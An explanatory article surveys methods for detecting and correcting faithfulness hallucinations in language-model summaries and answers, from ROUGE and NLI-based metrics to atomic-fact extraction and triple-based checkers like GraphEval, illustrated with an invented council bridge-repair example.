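# Detecting and correcting faithfulness hallucinations with entailment over extracted facts

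## What a faithfulness hallucination is and how a fact-by-fact check works

A large language model often writes from a document, for example when it summarises a report or answers a question from pages that a search engine has fetched. The document or set of fetched passages is the *source*, and the summary or answer is the *output*. A *faithfulness hallucination* is a statement in the output that the source does not support. Researchers also use "hallucination" for false statements in text that a model writes from memory, but checking those takes different methods because there is no source to compare the text with.

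Newer models still produce faithfulness hallucinations. Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a public leaderboard on which each model summarises more than 7,700 articles under an instruction to use only the information in the passage. A detection model then scores every summary. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the leaderboard's rates in late October 2026 for the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The best of the four hallucinated in 6.5 per cent of its summaries and the worst in 19.2 per cent. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 per cent, lower than all four. The detector also makes mistakes, so these rates are more useful for comparing models than for counting actual errors.

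One family of methods deals with such errors by splitting the output into small facts, testing each fact against the source, and prompting a language model to repair the ones that fail. Take an invented case, a local news item about a bridge:

> Source: On 3 May the council approved repairs to Mill Bridge costing £2 million.
>
> Output: In May the council approved £3 million of repairs to Mill Bridge after residents complained.

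The output reads well and gets most things right. It has the wrong cost, though, and the complaining residents appear nowhere in the source.

### Faithful to the source, true of the world

*Faithfulness* is agreement of the output with its source, whether or not the source is true, while *factuality* is agreement with the world. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a claim c as faithful if an ordinary reader would affirm the statement "According to the given doc, c is true".

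A claim can therefore be faithful without being true, or the reverse. If the newspaper misprinted the date and the council really voted on 3 June, an output that puts the approval in May is faithful but false. The last clause of the output would be true but still unfaithful if residents had in fact been writing angry letters about the bridge for a year.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the difference between faithfulness and factual correctness for questions with short reference answers. Here R is the reference, and R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for claim c. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold. It fails on factual correctness only if it contains a claim that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c) or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. A bare correct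 answer passes both tests. An answer fails both if it contradicts the reference or adds a false detail to a correct answer. A correct answer that adds a *true* detail missing from the reference is factually correct but unfaithful.

Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels of factual correctness on 900 question–answer pairs. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with the humans when the prompt asked about correctness instead of faithfulness. Faithfulness is usually the right thing to check in a summary or an answer from supplied documents, but the prompt has to ask about it explicitly.

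The literature does not consistently distinguish "factual" from "faithful". According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some papers take the source itself as the "fact", which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses "factual", "consistent", "grounded" and "faithful" interchangeably. The safe course is to go by what the human annotators compared the text with, not by the label on the result.

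### Contradicted and unsupported facts

The £3 million is a *contradicted* fact because the source rules it out. The complaint is an *unsupported* fact because the source neither states nor implies it. Papers usually call these *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations. The terms go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which used "intrinsic" somewhat more broadly, for any misrepresentation built from the source's own material.

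Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, made contradicted and unsupported test data from a travel company's texts. One original sentence gives the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. For the contradicted version, they had GPT-4o change the amount to 899.50. For the unsupported version, GPT-4o kept the amount and added that this is roughly what a new iPhone 14 costs. The added claim may well be true, but the customer's conversation with the travel agent contains nothing to confirm it.

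In medicine, either kind can hurt someone. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts a wrong dose as a contradiction and any clinical claim that goes beyond the supplied passages as an unsupported addition. It does not count omissions or refusals as faithfulness failures, because an answer that leaves something out has not invented anything.

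That exclusion is reasonable, but it means that a model that refuses every question gets a faithfulness score of 100 per cent. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), which tests models on long documents and with prompts that tell them not to make things up, reports that under such a prompt ChatGPT-5-mini had high faithfulness scores in the same conditions where it failed to extract the facts. Vectara's leaderboard guards against this by publishing each model's answer rate next to its hallucination rate. Repair needs a similar guard, since a program could remove every hallucination by deleting the whole output.

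### Natural language inference

These methods automatically test a fact against a source using *natural language inference* (NLI), a task from language research. The task takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and assigns one of three labels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the label as *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the negation of the hypothesis follows, and *neutral* otherwise. A hypothesis follows if a typical reader of the premise would conclude that it is most likely true, which is a looser standard than in logic.

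*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the field's first large collection of examples, about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. If the original caption describes two dogs running through a field, it follows that there are animals outdoors (entailment). The dogs might be puppies chasing a stick (neutral), but they can't be sitting on a couch (contradiction).

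People do not always agree on these labels. Bowman and colleagues collected four further judgements on each of nearly 57,000 pairs, and all five labels matched for only 58 per cent of them. Agreement was lowest for neutral, the label that unsupported facts should receive.

Two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same thing. Bowman and colleagues point out that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Atlantic contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Pacific only if both are about the same boat; otherwise the pair is neutral. The Mill Bridge output contradicts its source on cost because both sentences plainly concern the same repairs. If the council had approved two rounds of work that month, £3 million might have been the cost of the other round.

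In a faithfulness check, the source is the premise and the fact is the hypothesis. The order matters because "in May" follows from "on 3 May", but not the reverse.

An NLI classifier is a neural network that takes both texts as input and returns a probability for each label. It first computes three raw scores, say e for entailment, n for neutral and c for contradiction, and then converts them with a function called softmax:

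P(entailment) = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c))

The other two probabilities have the same denominator, with exp(n) or exp(c) as the numerator, so all three are positive and sum to one. Some checkers merge neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailed" class. This is enough to detect an error, but it loses the distinction between contradicted and unsupported facts, which the repair step can use. A language model with a suitable prompt can do the same job as a classifier. Whichever model scores the facts is called the *verifier*.

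This kind of verifier cannot determine whether a fact is true. Entailment is relative to the premise, so an NLI score cannot distinguish a true claim that the reference lacks from a false one, as Valjakka and colleagues note.

### Measuring a checker

Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Here, "unfaithful" is the class to detect.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that really are unfaithful.
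- *Recall* is the share of unfaithful outputs that the checker flags.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the accuracy on faithful outputs and the accuracy on unfaithful ones.

Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare, because a checker that passes every summary will score well. The same checker scores 50 per cent on balanced accuracy, which is why *SummaC* (2021), a benchmark for detecting inconsistent summaries, uses that measure.

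Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example with 1,000 texts, of which 83 violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 harmless texts. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and also on F1, although it misses 36 violations and Judge A misses only 20. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), but someone who has to read every flagged text by hand might still prefer Judge B.

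Some papers instead treat "faithful" as the class of interest. This also leaves balanced accuracy unchanged, but it changes precision and F1, so those scores may not be comparable between papers.

As of November 2026, the best checkers scored about 79.5 per cent balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets. Two checkers with nearly the same score can still make different mistakes, because balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines several models, scored 80.0 per cent, and one of those models alone scored 79.6. The combined system wrongly rejected fewer supported claims, by 2.7 percentage points, but it also caught fewer unsupported ones, by 2.0 points.

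### Why one score for the whole text is not enough

The simplest check would take the whole source as premise and the whole output as hypothesis. Vectara's leaderboard works this way, giving each summary one score between 0 and 1 and counting anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. That is enough for ranking models, but it gives little help to an editor who has to correct a summary. Si and colleagues likewise criticize detectors that return only a label, because users cannot tell from it where the error is. Even a correct verdict of "contradiction" on the Mill Bridge output would not show that the cost is wrong or that the complaint has a separate problem.

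A whole-text check also misses errors. Logically, a single false detail means that a text does not follow from its source, but trained classifiers are less strict and can accept a text that is mostly correct. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) ran an NLI classifier on entire news articles and their summaries. Most of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful (precision 0.833), but it missed almost half of the unfaithful summaries (recall 0.517).

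When they split the summaries into claims and used the same classifier on each, recall rose to at least 0.96 and precision fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. The second method also cut the articles into passages of several sizes, and it flagged a whole summary as soon as the evidence against one claim matched or outweighed the evidence for it. Those choices surely account for some of the extra recall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

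### The four steps, on Mill Bridge

A fact-by-fact check *splits* the output into facts, *scores* each fact against the source, *aggregates* the scores into a verdict on the whole output, and *repairs* the facts that failed. In Sansford and colleagues' system, a language model turns the output into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (council, approved, repairs). An NLI model then estimates the probability that each triple is hallucinated, and the system flags the whole output if any triple scores above 0.5. An extension called GraphCorrect prompts a language model to correct the failing triples and put the corrections back into the text.

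With short sentences in place of triples, the Mill Bridge output comes apart like this:

| Fact | What the source has | Label | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: The council approved repairs to Mill Bridge. | The same statement | Entailment | Keep |
| F2: The council approved the repairs in May. | "On 3 May" | Entailment | Keep |
| F3: The repairs to Mill Bridge cost £3 million. | "£2 million" | Contradiction | Replace the amount |
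| F4: Residents had complained. | Nothing | Neutral | Delete |

**Split.** Each fact has to make sense on its own, which is why F3 names the bridge. The split drops the word "after", which suggested that the complaints prompted the vote. This does no harm here because F4 fails anyway. In another text, the error might be in the lost connection, and no later step could detect it.

To score the facts, the verifier takes the source as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. Checking F2 requires a small inference from a date to a month. F3 and F4 fail with different labels, and both become *flagged facts*.

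The results for each fact are then combined into one result for the whole output. A strict rule counts the whole output as unfaithful if any fact is flagged. A milder rule reports the share of facts that the source supports, which is two out of four in this example. A hospital would probably want the strict rule for a discharge summary, but the share is more informative for comparing two drafts that both contain errors.

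**Repair.** The source has the right value for F3, so a language model can replace £3 million with £2 million. For F4 it has nothing to put in. The system in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), which swaps suspect names and other entities in a summary for ones from the source, ran into exactly this. Where the source contained no correct replacement the system could not find one, and a wrong swap introduced a new error made from the source's own material. Deleting F4 is safer, and it leaves:

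> In May the council approved £2 million of repairs to Mill Bridge.

If the residents really had complained, the repair has removed a true statement. By the standard of faithfulness, that is the correct result.

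## Earlier metrics for factual consistency

The four steps come from a series of attempts to measure automatically whether a summary agrees with its source. Most of these papers use the term *factual consistency* for faithfulness. Nearly all the results below date from 2019 to 2024, when both summarisers and checkers were much weaker than today's, but they are still the best explanation of the present procedure's design.

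### Word overlap

For years the standard automatic score for a summary was ROUGE, which compares it with a *reference summary* written by a person. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines the basic version over *n-grams*, sequences of n words:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference summary that also occur in the output) / (all n-grams of the reference summary)

Suppose the reference summary for the bridge story is "In May the council approved £2 million of repairs to Mill Bridge", which has twelve words. An output that changes only the amount, to £3 million, matches eleven of them and scores 0.92 on ROUGE-1. The faithful paraphrase "Councillors agreed in May to spend £2 million on fixing Mill Bridge" matches seven and scores 0.58.

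Longer n-grams do not solve the problem. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words shared in the same order, scores the first candidate higher, but only by 0.75 to 0.5.

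ROUGE also does not compare a summary with its source. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers check 100 summaries from each of three systems against the articles. The system with the fewest incorrect summaries (8 per cent) had the lowest ROUGE-1 score, 39.5. The other two scored 40.9 and 41.5, but about a quarter of their summaries contained errors.

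Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, still use the metric as a baseline. They report a correlation of 0.53 with human judgements when they average the scores of each of 16 summarisation systems over 100 articles. Such averages can help to rank systems, but they are little help in judging whether a particular summary contains an error.

### Entailment between texts and between sentences

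NLI was an obvious alternative, since a faithful summary should follow from its source. Falke and colleagues used it to choose among several candidate summaries of the same article. They gave a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ the score

σ(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max over d of N(d, sⱼ)

where N(d, sⱼ) is the probability, according to an NLI model, that source sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ. The maximum picks the source sentence that best supports each summary sentence, on the reasoning that one is enough. The mean is there because every summary sentence needs support.

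The rule was sensible, but the NLI models of the time were not reliable enough for it to work well. Falke and colleagues took 107 articles for which a summariser had produced both correct and incorrect candidates. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect in 42.1 per cent of cases. Reranking with BERT, then a new kind of pretrained language model, cut this to 28.0 per cent, but two of the five NLI models raised the error rate. Another, ESIM, lowered it slightly on these articles but raised it from 26 to 29 per cent on new ones.

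One of their examples suggests why. The source reports that a house built for a former Australian prime minister was opened for inspection just after his death. A summary sentence incorrectly describes the home as "built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96 per cent, presumably because nearly every word in it also occurs in the source.

Falke and colleagues also made a simpler test of 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. Their best model chose the incorrect sentence in 32.4 per cent of cases, and people chose it in 16.1 per cent. Later papers used this test to compare very different methods.

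Maynez and colleagues got a more encouraging result a year later. They had annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, then checked which automatic scores tracked those judgements. Entailment by the whole article had a rank correlation of 0.431 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1. When they picked the most strongly entailed summary from four systems for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose to only 31.5 per cent, from 26.9 per cent for the best single system. They also warned that a system could easily score well on entailment by copying an article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

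Both papers used NLI models trained on pairs of single sentences, whereas a news article may have thirty or more sentences. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) found that a model trained on such short premises ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but could not do the same for summaries of whole documents. Results improved steadily as the premises in the training data got longer.

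No suitable training data existed, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) generated their own for FactCC, the checker they introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They took single sentences from news articles and labelled them consistent, along with paraphrases made by translating the sentences into another language and back. To create inconsistent examples, they swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a "not". This produced about a million article-sentence pairs. On 503 real summary sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2 per cent. The same base model trained on ordinary NLI data reached 51.5 per cent, barely better than guessing.

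A classifier trained on artificial errors may learn to recognise signs of how they were made. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, tested a model trained on sentences with randomly swapped words. It scored 98.5 per cent on more such sentences and 71.6 per cent on data built from the outputs of a real paraphrasing model. It scored only 29.6 per cent on sentences where a correct synonym had replaced a word, so it mistook most of these harmless changes for errors. Similarly, FactCC did well on its own test set but averaged only 62.8 per cent over six datasets in *SummaC*. Researchers later generated subtler errors. *AMRFact* (2023), for example, turns a correct summary into a graph of its meaning, alters the graph and converts it back into text.

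### SummaC: a matrix of sentence pairs

*SummaC* went back to ordinary NLI models and to Falke and colleagues' scoring rule. It splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N sentences, runs the NLI model on every pair and puts the entailment probabilities in an M × N matrix. This is the matrix for one of the paper's examples, a four-sentence source with a three-sentence summary:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
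|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The summary's score is the mean of the bottom row, (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, it would be 0.985. An NLI model given the whole source as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis returned an entailment probability of 0.91, which did not reveal the problem with the third sentence.

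The maximum depends on a single score, and NLI models sometimes give a high score to the wrong pair. *SummaC* therefore has a second version that uses every score in a column. It sorts the scores into 50 bins and passes the counts through a small trained layer, which returns one score per summary sentence. This version raised balanced accuracy from 72.1 to 74.4 per cent on a benchmark of six datasets, but a low score is harder to trace to its cause.

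*SummaC* attributes its success to the use of sentence pairs, but its results only partly support this. With an NLI model trained on MultiNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 70.3 per cent under the max-then-mean rule. A second model, whose training data also included the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, scored 72.1 per cent both on whole texts and on sentence pairs. Its best result under the same rule, 73.1 per cent, came from checking each summary sentence against the whole source. Splitting the source seems mainly to have helped models that handled long premises poorly.

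Taking the maximum can also give a faithful summary a low score when its support is spread over several source sentences. Suppose one sentence of the bridge story reports that the council approved the repairs on 3 May and the next gives their cost as £2 million. The summary "In May the council approved £2 million of repairs" is faithful, but neither sentence entails it alone, so the maximum is low. *SummaC* acknowledges this limit. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) addresses it by ranking the source sentences for each summary sentence and adding them to the premise one at a time, starting with the strongest.

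Another weakness is that a sentence-level score does not show which detail is false when a summary sentence contains one false detail and four true ones.

### Units smaller than a sentence

Goyal and Durrett's metric, DAE, tests the grammatical links between words. A dependency parser connects each word to the word that it depends on. In "the council approved repairs", one link (an *arc*) joins "approved" to its subject "council" and another joins it to its object "repairs". For each arc in the output, a trained model estimates the probability that the source supports the relation. If h is the output sentence, x the source and d(h) the set of arcs in h, the score is the mean over arcs:

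F(h, x) = (1 / |d(h)|) × Σ F(a, x), summed over the arcs a in d(h)

Goyal and Durrett score a sentence by the mean of its arc scores. Their definition makes a sentence unfaithful if even one arc is unsupported, so the minimum would be the natural choice, but they found it "very unstable."

The training labels came from a paraphrasing model. An arc in one of its lowest-ranked outputs was generally counted as unsupported if it appeared in neither the original sentence nor a good paraphrase. These automatic labels agreed with manual ones 82 per cent of the time.

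On Falke and colleagues' 373 pairs, DAE preferred the correct sentence in 83.6 per cent of cases, almost as often as people did (83.9). An ordinary NLI classifier built on the same pretrained model scored 82.0, only about six pairs fewer. A second comparison gives better evidence for using small units. Goyal and Durrett trained both kinds of model on equal numbers of examples derived from the same NLI collection, and the arc-level model scored 78.5 per cent, compared with 68.8 for the sentence-level model.

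Arcs don't mark negation or quantity, so the model has to infer these from the surrounding words. DAE was also less accurate with synonyms than with invented content. Because an arc is not a sentence, there is no obvious way to use one as the hypothesis for an off-the-shelf NLI model.

*FactGraph* (2022) uses a richer structure called Abstract Meaning Representation, which represents each sentence as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are relations such as who did what to whom. The metric builds these graphs for both the source and the summary, and its classifier takes the graphs and the original texts as input. A parsing error in either the source or the summary can therefore affect the result.

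Kryściński and colleagues describe a simpler 2019 metric by Goodrich and others that extracts subject–relation–object triples from both texts and computes the share of summary triples that also occur in the source. The metric had difficulty with negation and with different names for the same relation. For example, a program that compares triples may not match "the council approved repairs" with "the council gave the go-ahead for repairs", although any reader would. Maynez and colleagues tried measures of this type on their BBC summaries, and every system scored poorly, with no significant differences between systems.

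### Questions and answers

Another family of metrics compares answers to questions instead of comparing sentences. If a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the summary and from the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) built the metric QAGS on this idea in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. One of their examples is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scores his first try of the season. The generated summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield, a teammate whose retirement the article mentions.

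1. A program picks names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers, among them "Kevin Sinfield".
2. A question-generation model writes a question for that answer: "Who scored their first try of the season?"
3. A question-answering model answers from the summary ("Kevin Sinfield") and then from the source ("Joel Moon").
4. The metric compares the two answers by F1 over their words. These have no word in common, so the question scores 0. "Sinfield" against "Kevin Sinfield" would score 2/3.
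5. The score for the summary is the mean over all questions, normally 20.

The example has two more questions. One asks who was sent to Leeds for the first time. The summary's answer is "Ryan Hall", but the source doesn't contain an answer, so the score is again 0. The other asks how many matches the team won. The answer from both texts is "six matches", so the score is 1. The mean of the three scores is 0.33.

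That last question shows a weakness of the method, which tests only the answer and can miss false information in the question itself. The article reports an *unbeaten* run of six matches, which could include draws, but the question is worded as if all six were wins, and the answers still match. Maynez and colleagues found similar cases. One summary said that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed. The question "What type of mine has collapsed?" had the answer "coal" in both the summary and the article, although annotators had marked content in the summary as hallucinated.

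Other metrics in the family differ mainly in where the questions come from. According to *SummaC*, FEQA also generates questions from the summary, while QuestEval adds a second set from the source, so it also penalises omissions. QAFactEval (2022) kept the basic sequence and looked for the best component at each step.

QAGS had a correlation of 0.545 with human judgements on 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.287 for the best version of ROUGE. On BBC summaries, which reword the source much more heavily, the correlations were 0.175 for QAGS and 0.132 for ROUGE. Maynez and colleagues' question-answering measure reached only 0.044 on BBC summaries. They suspected that errors in writing the questions added to errors in answering them.

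*SummaC* ran most of these methods on its benchmark in 2021:

| Method | What it compares | Balanced accuracy (%) | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | Answers to questions | 58.7 | 34 |
| Plain NLI | Whole source and whole summary | 61.3 | 6,200 |
| FactCC | Source and summary, after synthetic training | 62.8 | 13,900 |
| DAE | Source and dependency arcs | 64.2 | 755 |
| QuestEval | Answers to questions, both directions | 69.4 | 23 |
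| SummaC, max then mean | Pairs of sentences | 72.1 | 435 |
| SummaC, trained version | Pairs of sentences | 74.4 | 433 |

The methods use different underlying models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the unit. The researchers also used labelled examples from each dataset to set each method's threshold for that dataset, so accuracy is likely to be lower on new material without such labels.

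### General scorers trained on many datasets

Another approach, in use by 2022, was to train one large model on many kinds of data. Sansford and colleagues describe one such model, named after the TRUE benchmark, which was trained on three NLI collections, two fact-checking datasets and a set of paraphrase pairs. It takes up 45.5 GB of memory, while a checker from Vectara that they also tested needs less than 1 GB. TrueTeacher, a successor to the TRUE model, replaced FactCC's artificial errors with model-written summaries labeled by a language model. According to Katwe and colleagues, AlignScore learned a single "alignment" score from 4.7 million examples in 15 datasets.

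Broader training made these scorers less dependent on one style of text, but each still returns a single number, which does not show where an error is.

Katwe and colleagues use a version of SummaC as a baseline that averages one minus the probability of contradiction, whereas the original uses entailment. In their version, a sentence whose content is absent from the source can score almost as high as one the source supports, so the results are not comparable with those of the original.

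*ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) found that ChatGPT, a general language model, scored higher than humans on Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs without any training examples. In some cases, though, it missed an error in a summary shown on its own and then correctly picked the better of two summaries. A checker normally sees only one output, so success at ranking pairs is weaker evidence of its usefulness than early researchers hoped.

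### How atomic facts became the standard unit

The idea of cutting a text into facts came from human evaluation. People find it hard to give a summary a mark out of five, and easier to decide whether it contains one particular piece of information. The Pyramid method of 2004 already worked with small units of content. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, refined it into a procedure with two steps. First, the researchers write *atomic content units* for a reference summary, each with one elementary fact and the minimum of context. Annotators then mark which units appear in a system's summary s. If A is the set of units and Aₛ the subset that they find in s, the score is

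f(s, A) = |Aₛ| / |A|

The reference summary for Mill Bridge might yield three units: the council approved repairs to the bridge, it did so in May, and the repairs cost £2 million. The output from the previous section matches two and scores 0.67. The invented complaint does not lower the score because no unit mentions residents. The score measures recall, or how much of the important content a summary includes, rather than faithfulness.

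Smaller units made the annotators more consistent. Their agreement was about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 for crowd workers in two earlier collections. But Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible. This was tolerable in their work because they scored every system against the same list of units, but it is a bigger problem for a faithfulness checker, which makes a new list for every output.

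FActScore (2023) turned the comparison round. It takes the facts from the *output*, a biography written by a language model, and looks for each of them in Wikipedia:

FActScore = (facts in the output that Wikipedia supports) / (all facts in the output)

The metric measures precision, so it penalises invented facts. It returns a list of the facts that failed along with the score. A language model splits the text into facts, so the method needs neither a reference summary nor hours of manual work.

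Precision alone rewards caution, however. A biography with a single true sentence gets a perfect score. SAFE (2024), which checks facts with a search engine instead of a fixed encyclopedia, comes with a score that adds a recall term. If S facts have support, N do not, and a reader wants about K facts, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. With K = 60, an answer with 30 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.6. An answer with one supported fact and nothing else scores 0.03.

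### Checking against a source instead of the world

FActScore and SAFE measure factuality, and a faithfulness check can use the same list of facts but has to read the results differently.

In an open-world check, a fact may fail because the search did not find the right page. A checker with a fixed source has all the relevant evidence from the start. If the verifier can read the whole source, a fact that is absent from it is unsupported. Long sources have to be searched, so the checker may again miss the right passage.

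SAFE and faithfulness checks also treat true additions differently. If a local news site had reported the residents' complaints about Mill Bridge, SAFE could count the fourth fact as supported, while a faithfulness check would still flag it. This difference rarely mattered in practice in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the additions in their summaries were false. Today's models have much more factual knowledge, so more of their additions may well be true, which makes a high rate of flagged facts weaker evidence that readers are being misled.

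The recall term does not carry over directly either, because no fixed K suits every summary. The right number of facts depends on what the source contains and how long the summary should be. A check for omissions therefore has to start from the source or a reference summary, as QuestEval and atomic content units do.

### What the present procedure took from each

| Part of the procedure | Where it comes from |
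|---|---|
| Short sentences with one fact each | Atomic content units, which people wrote by hand; FActScore had a language model write them |
| Triples | Goodrich and others' metric, which matched them against triples from the source |
| Entailment as the test of support | Falke and colleagues, Maynez and colleagues |
| A small unit checked against the full source | FactCC for sentences, DAE for parts of sentences |
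| The best-supporting passage counts | Falke and colleagues, then *SummaC* |
| The share of supported facts as the overall score | FActScore |
| One bad unit condemns the whole text | The rule by which Falke and colleagues turned crowd workers' labels for single sentences into a label for the summary |

GraphEval (Sansford et al.) and ACUEval both combine several of these parts, but GraphEval uses triples as its facts and ACUEval uses atomic content units.

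*SummaC* mentions two earlier methods for correcting errors, both from 2020. Cao and others trained a correction model on summaries they had corrupted using rules, and found that it did not transfer well to real errors, much as FactCC's training did not transfer well to other datasets. Dong and others used question answering to locate the wrong words and a second model to replace them. Current systems also separate finding an error from fixing it, but they pass any fact that fails the check to a general language model, which needs no training on artificial errors.

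## Splitting a text into facts that can be checked

The verifier tests only the facts it receives, so it cannot catch a false detail that the model splitting the text (the *extractor*) has left out. If the extractor adds a statement that is not in the output, the verifier may flag the output for it. Most systems prompt a language model to split the text. They differ mainly in the form of the facts and in how far the model may depart from the original wording.

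### The same sentence in different forms

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the choice of unit with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." The date and the exclusion are *modifiers*, which limit what the main statement covers. The last three rows of the table are output from real systems, and the row of atomic facts is an added illustration.

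| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Unchanged |
| Atomic facts | France has a population of 64.5 million. The figure is for 2026. The figure leaves out the overseas departments. |
| Triples (RefChecker, 2024) | (France, has population of, 64.5 million); (France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments); (France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026) |
| Claim with its modifiers (VeriScore, 2024) | As of 2026, the population of France, excluding overseas departments, was 64.5 million. |
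| Triple with qualifiers (TriQua) | (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the date (time: 2026) and one for the excluded departments |

RefChecker's first triple omits both modifiers. If the source also gives a larger total that includes the overseas departments, a verifier could wrongly judge the two figures contradictory. The other two triples restore the modifiers, but both repeat the number, so a single mistake in the number would make all three triples fail.

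VeriScore's claim keeps the conditions under which the number is right, but a wrong year makes the whole claim fail, including the correct population. TriQua tries to keep the conditions without failing the whole claim over one error, by attaching each modifier to the triple as a separate *qualifier*. The verifier receives the complete statement and marks the part that is wrong.

A TriQua qualifier can give a triple's time, place, condition, cause, position in a sequence of events, information source or some other restriction. It may modify only the triple, not another qualifier. A general property of the subject or object normally becomes a separate triple. In one example in TriQua's prompt, an explosion at a chemical plant gets the qualifier "cause: oil leak", but the fact that the plant produces paraxylene becomes its own triple.

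Negations and hedges such as "may" stay inside the relation, because moving them elsewhere could turn "may reduce" into "reduces". If a text reports someone else's claim, the triple's subject is the person or body that made the claim, and its object is the claim itself. The verifier then checks whether the source attributes the claim to that person or body.

Modifiers are common enough to matter. In biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua attached qualifiers to 44 per cent of the facts, with an average of 1.3 each.

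### GraphEval's extraction prompt, step by step

The prompt that Sansford and colleagues wrote for GraphEval is a good example of how to extract plain triples. It takes one call to a language model, which works through these steps:

1. **Entities.** The model lists every entity in the output. Entities should be simple, like the subjects of Wikipedia articles. For the Mill Bridge output, the list might be: the council, repairs to Mill Bridge, £3 million, May, residents.
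2. **Coreference.** The model finds all expressions that refer to the same entity and merges them, so that "the council" and a later "it" do not become two entries.
3. **Relations.** The model links the entities in triples, such as (repairs to Mill Bridge, cost, £3 million).
4. **Sentence check.** Each triple must have exactly three non-empty parts. The model joins them and discards the triple if the result makes no sense as a sentence.

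The prompt also contains instructions to include all the information and not to split related information if this could change its meaning. In one worked example, a sentence about Italy having 3.6 times more coronavirus cases than China becomes a single triple, with the whole comparison as the relation between "Italy" and "China". A finer split, such as (Italy, had, cases of coronavirus), would lose the part most likely to be wrong.

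"Residents complained" does not fit this format because it has a subject and a verb but no object. The model might write (residents, complained about, Mill Bridge), although the output does not mention what they complained about. It might also discard the triple as incomplete, leaving the invented complaint unchecked. The instruction to discard incomplete triples conflicts here with the one to include everything. Sansford and colleagues acknowledge that this stage can lose information.

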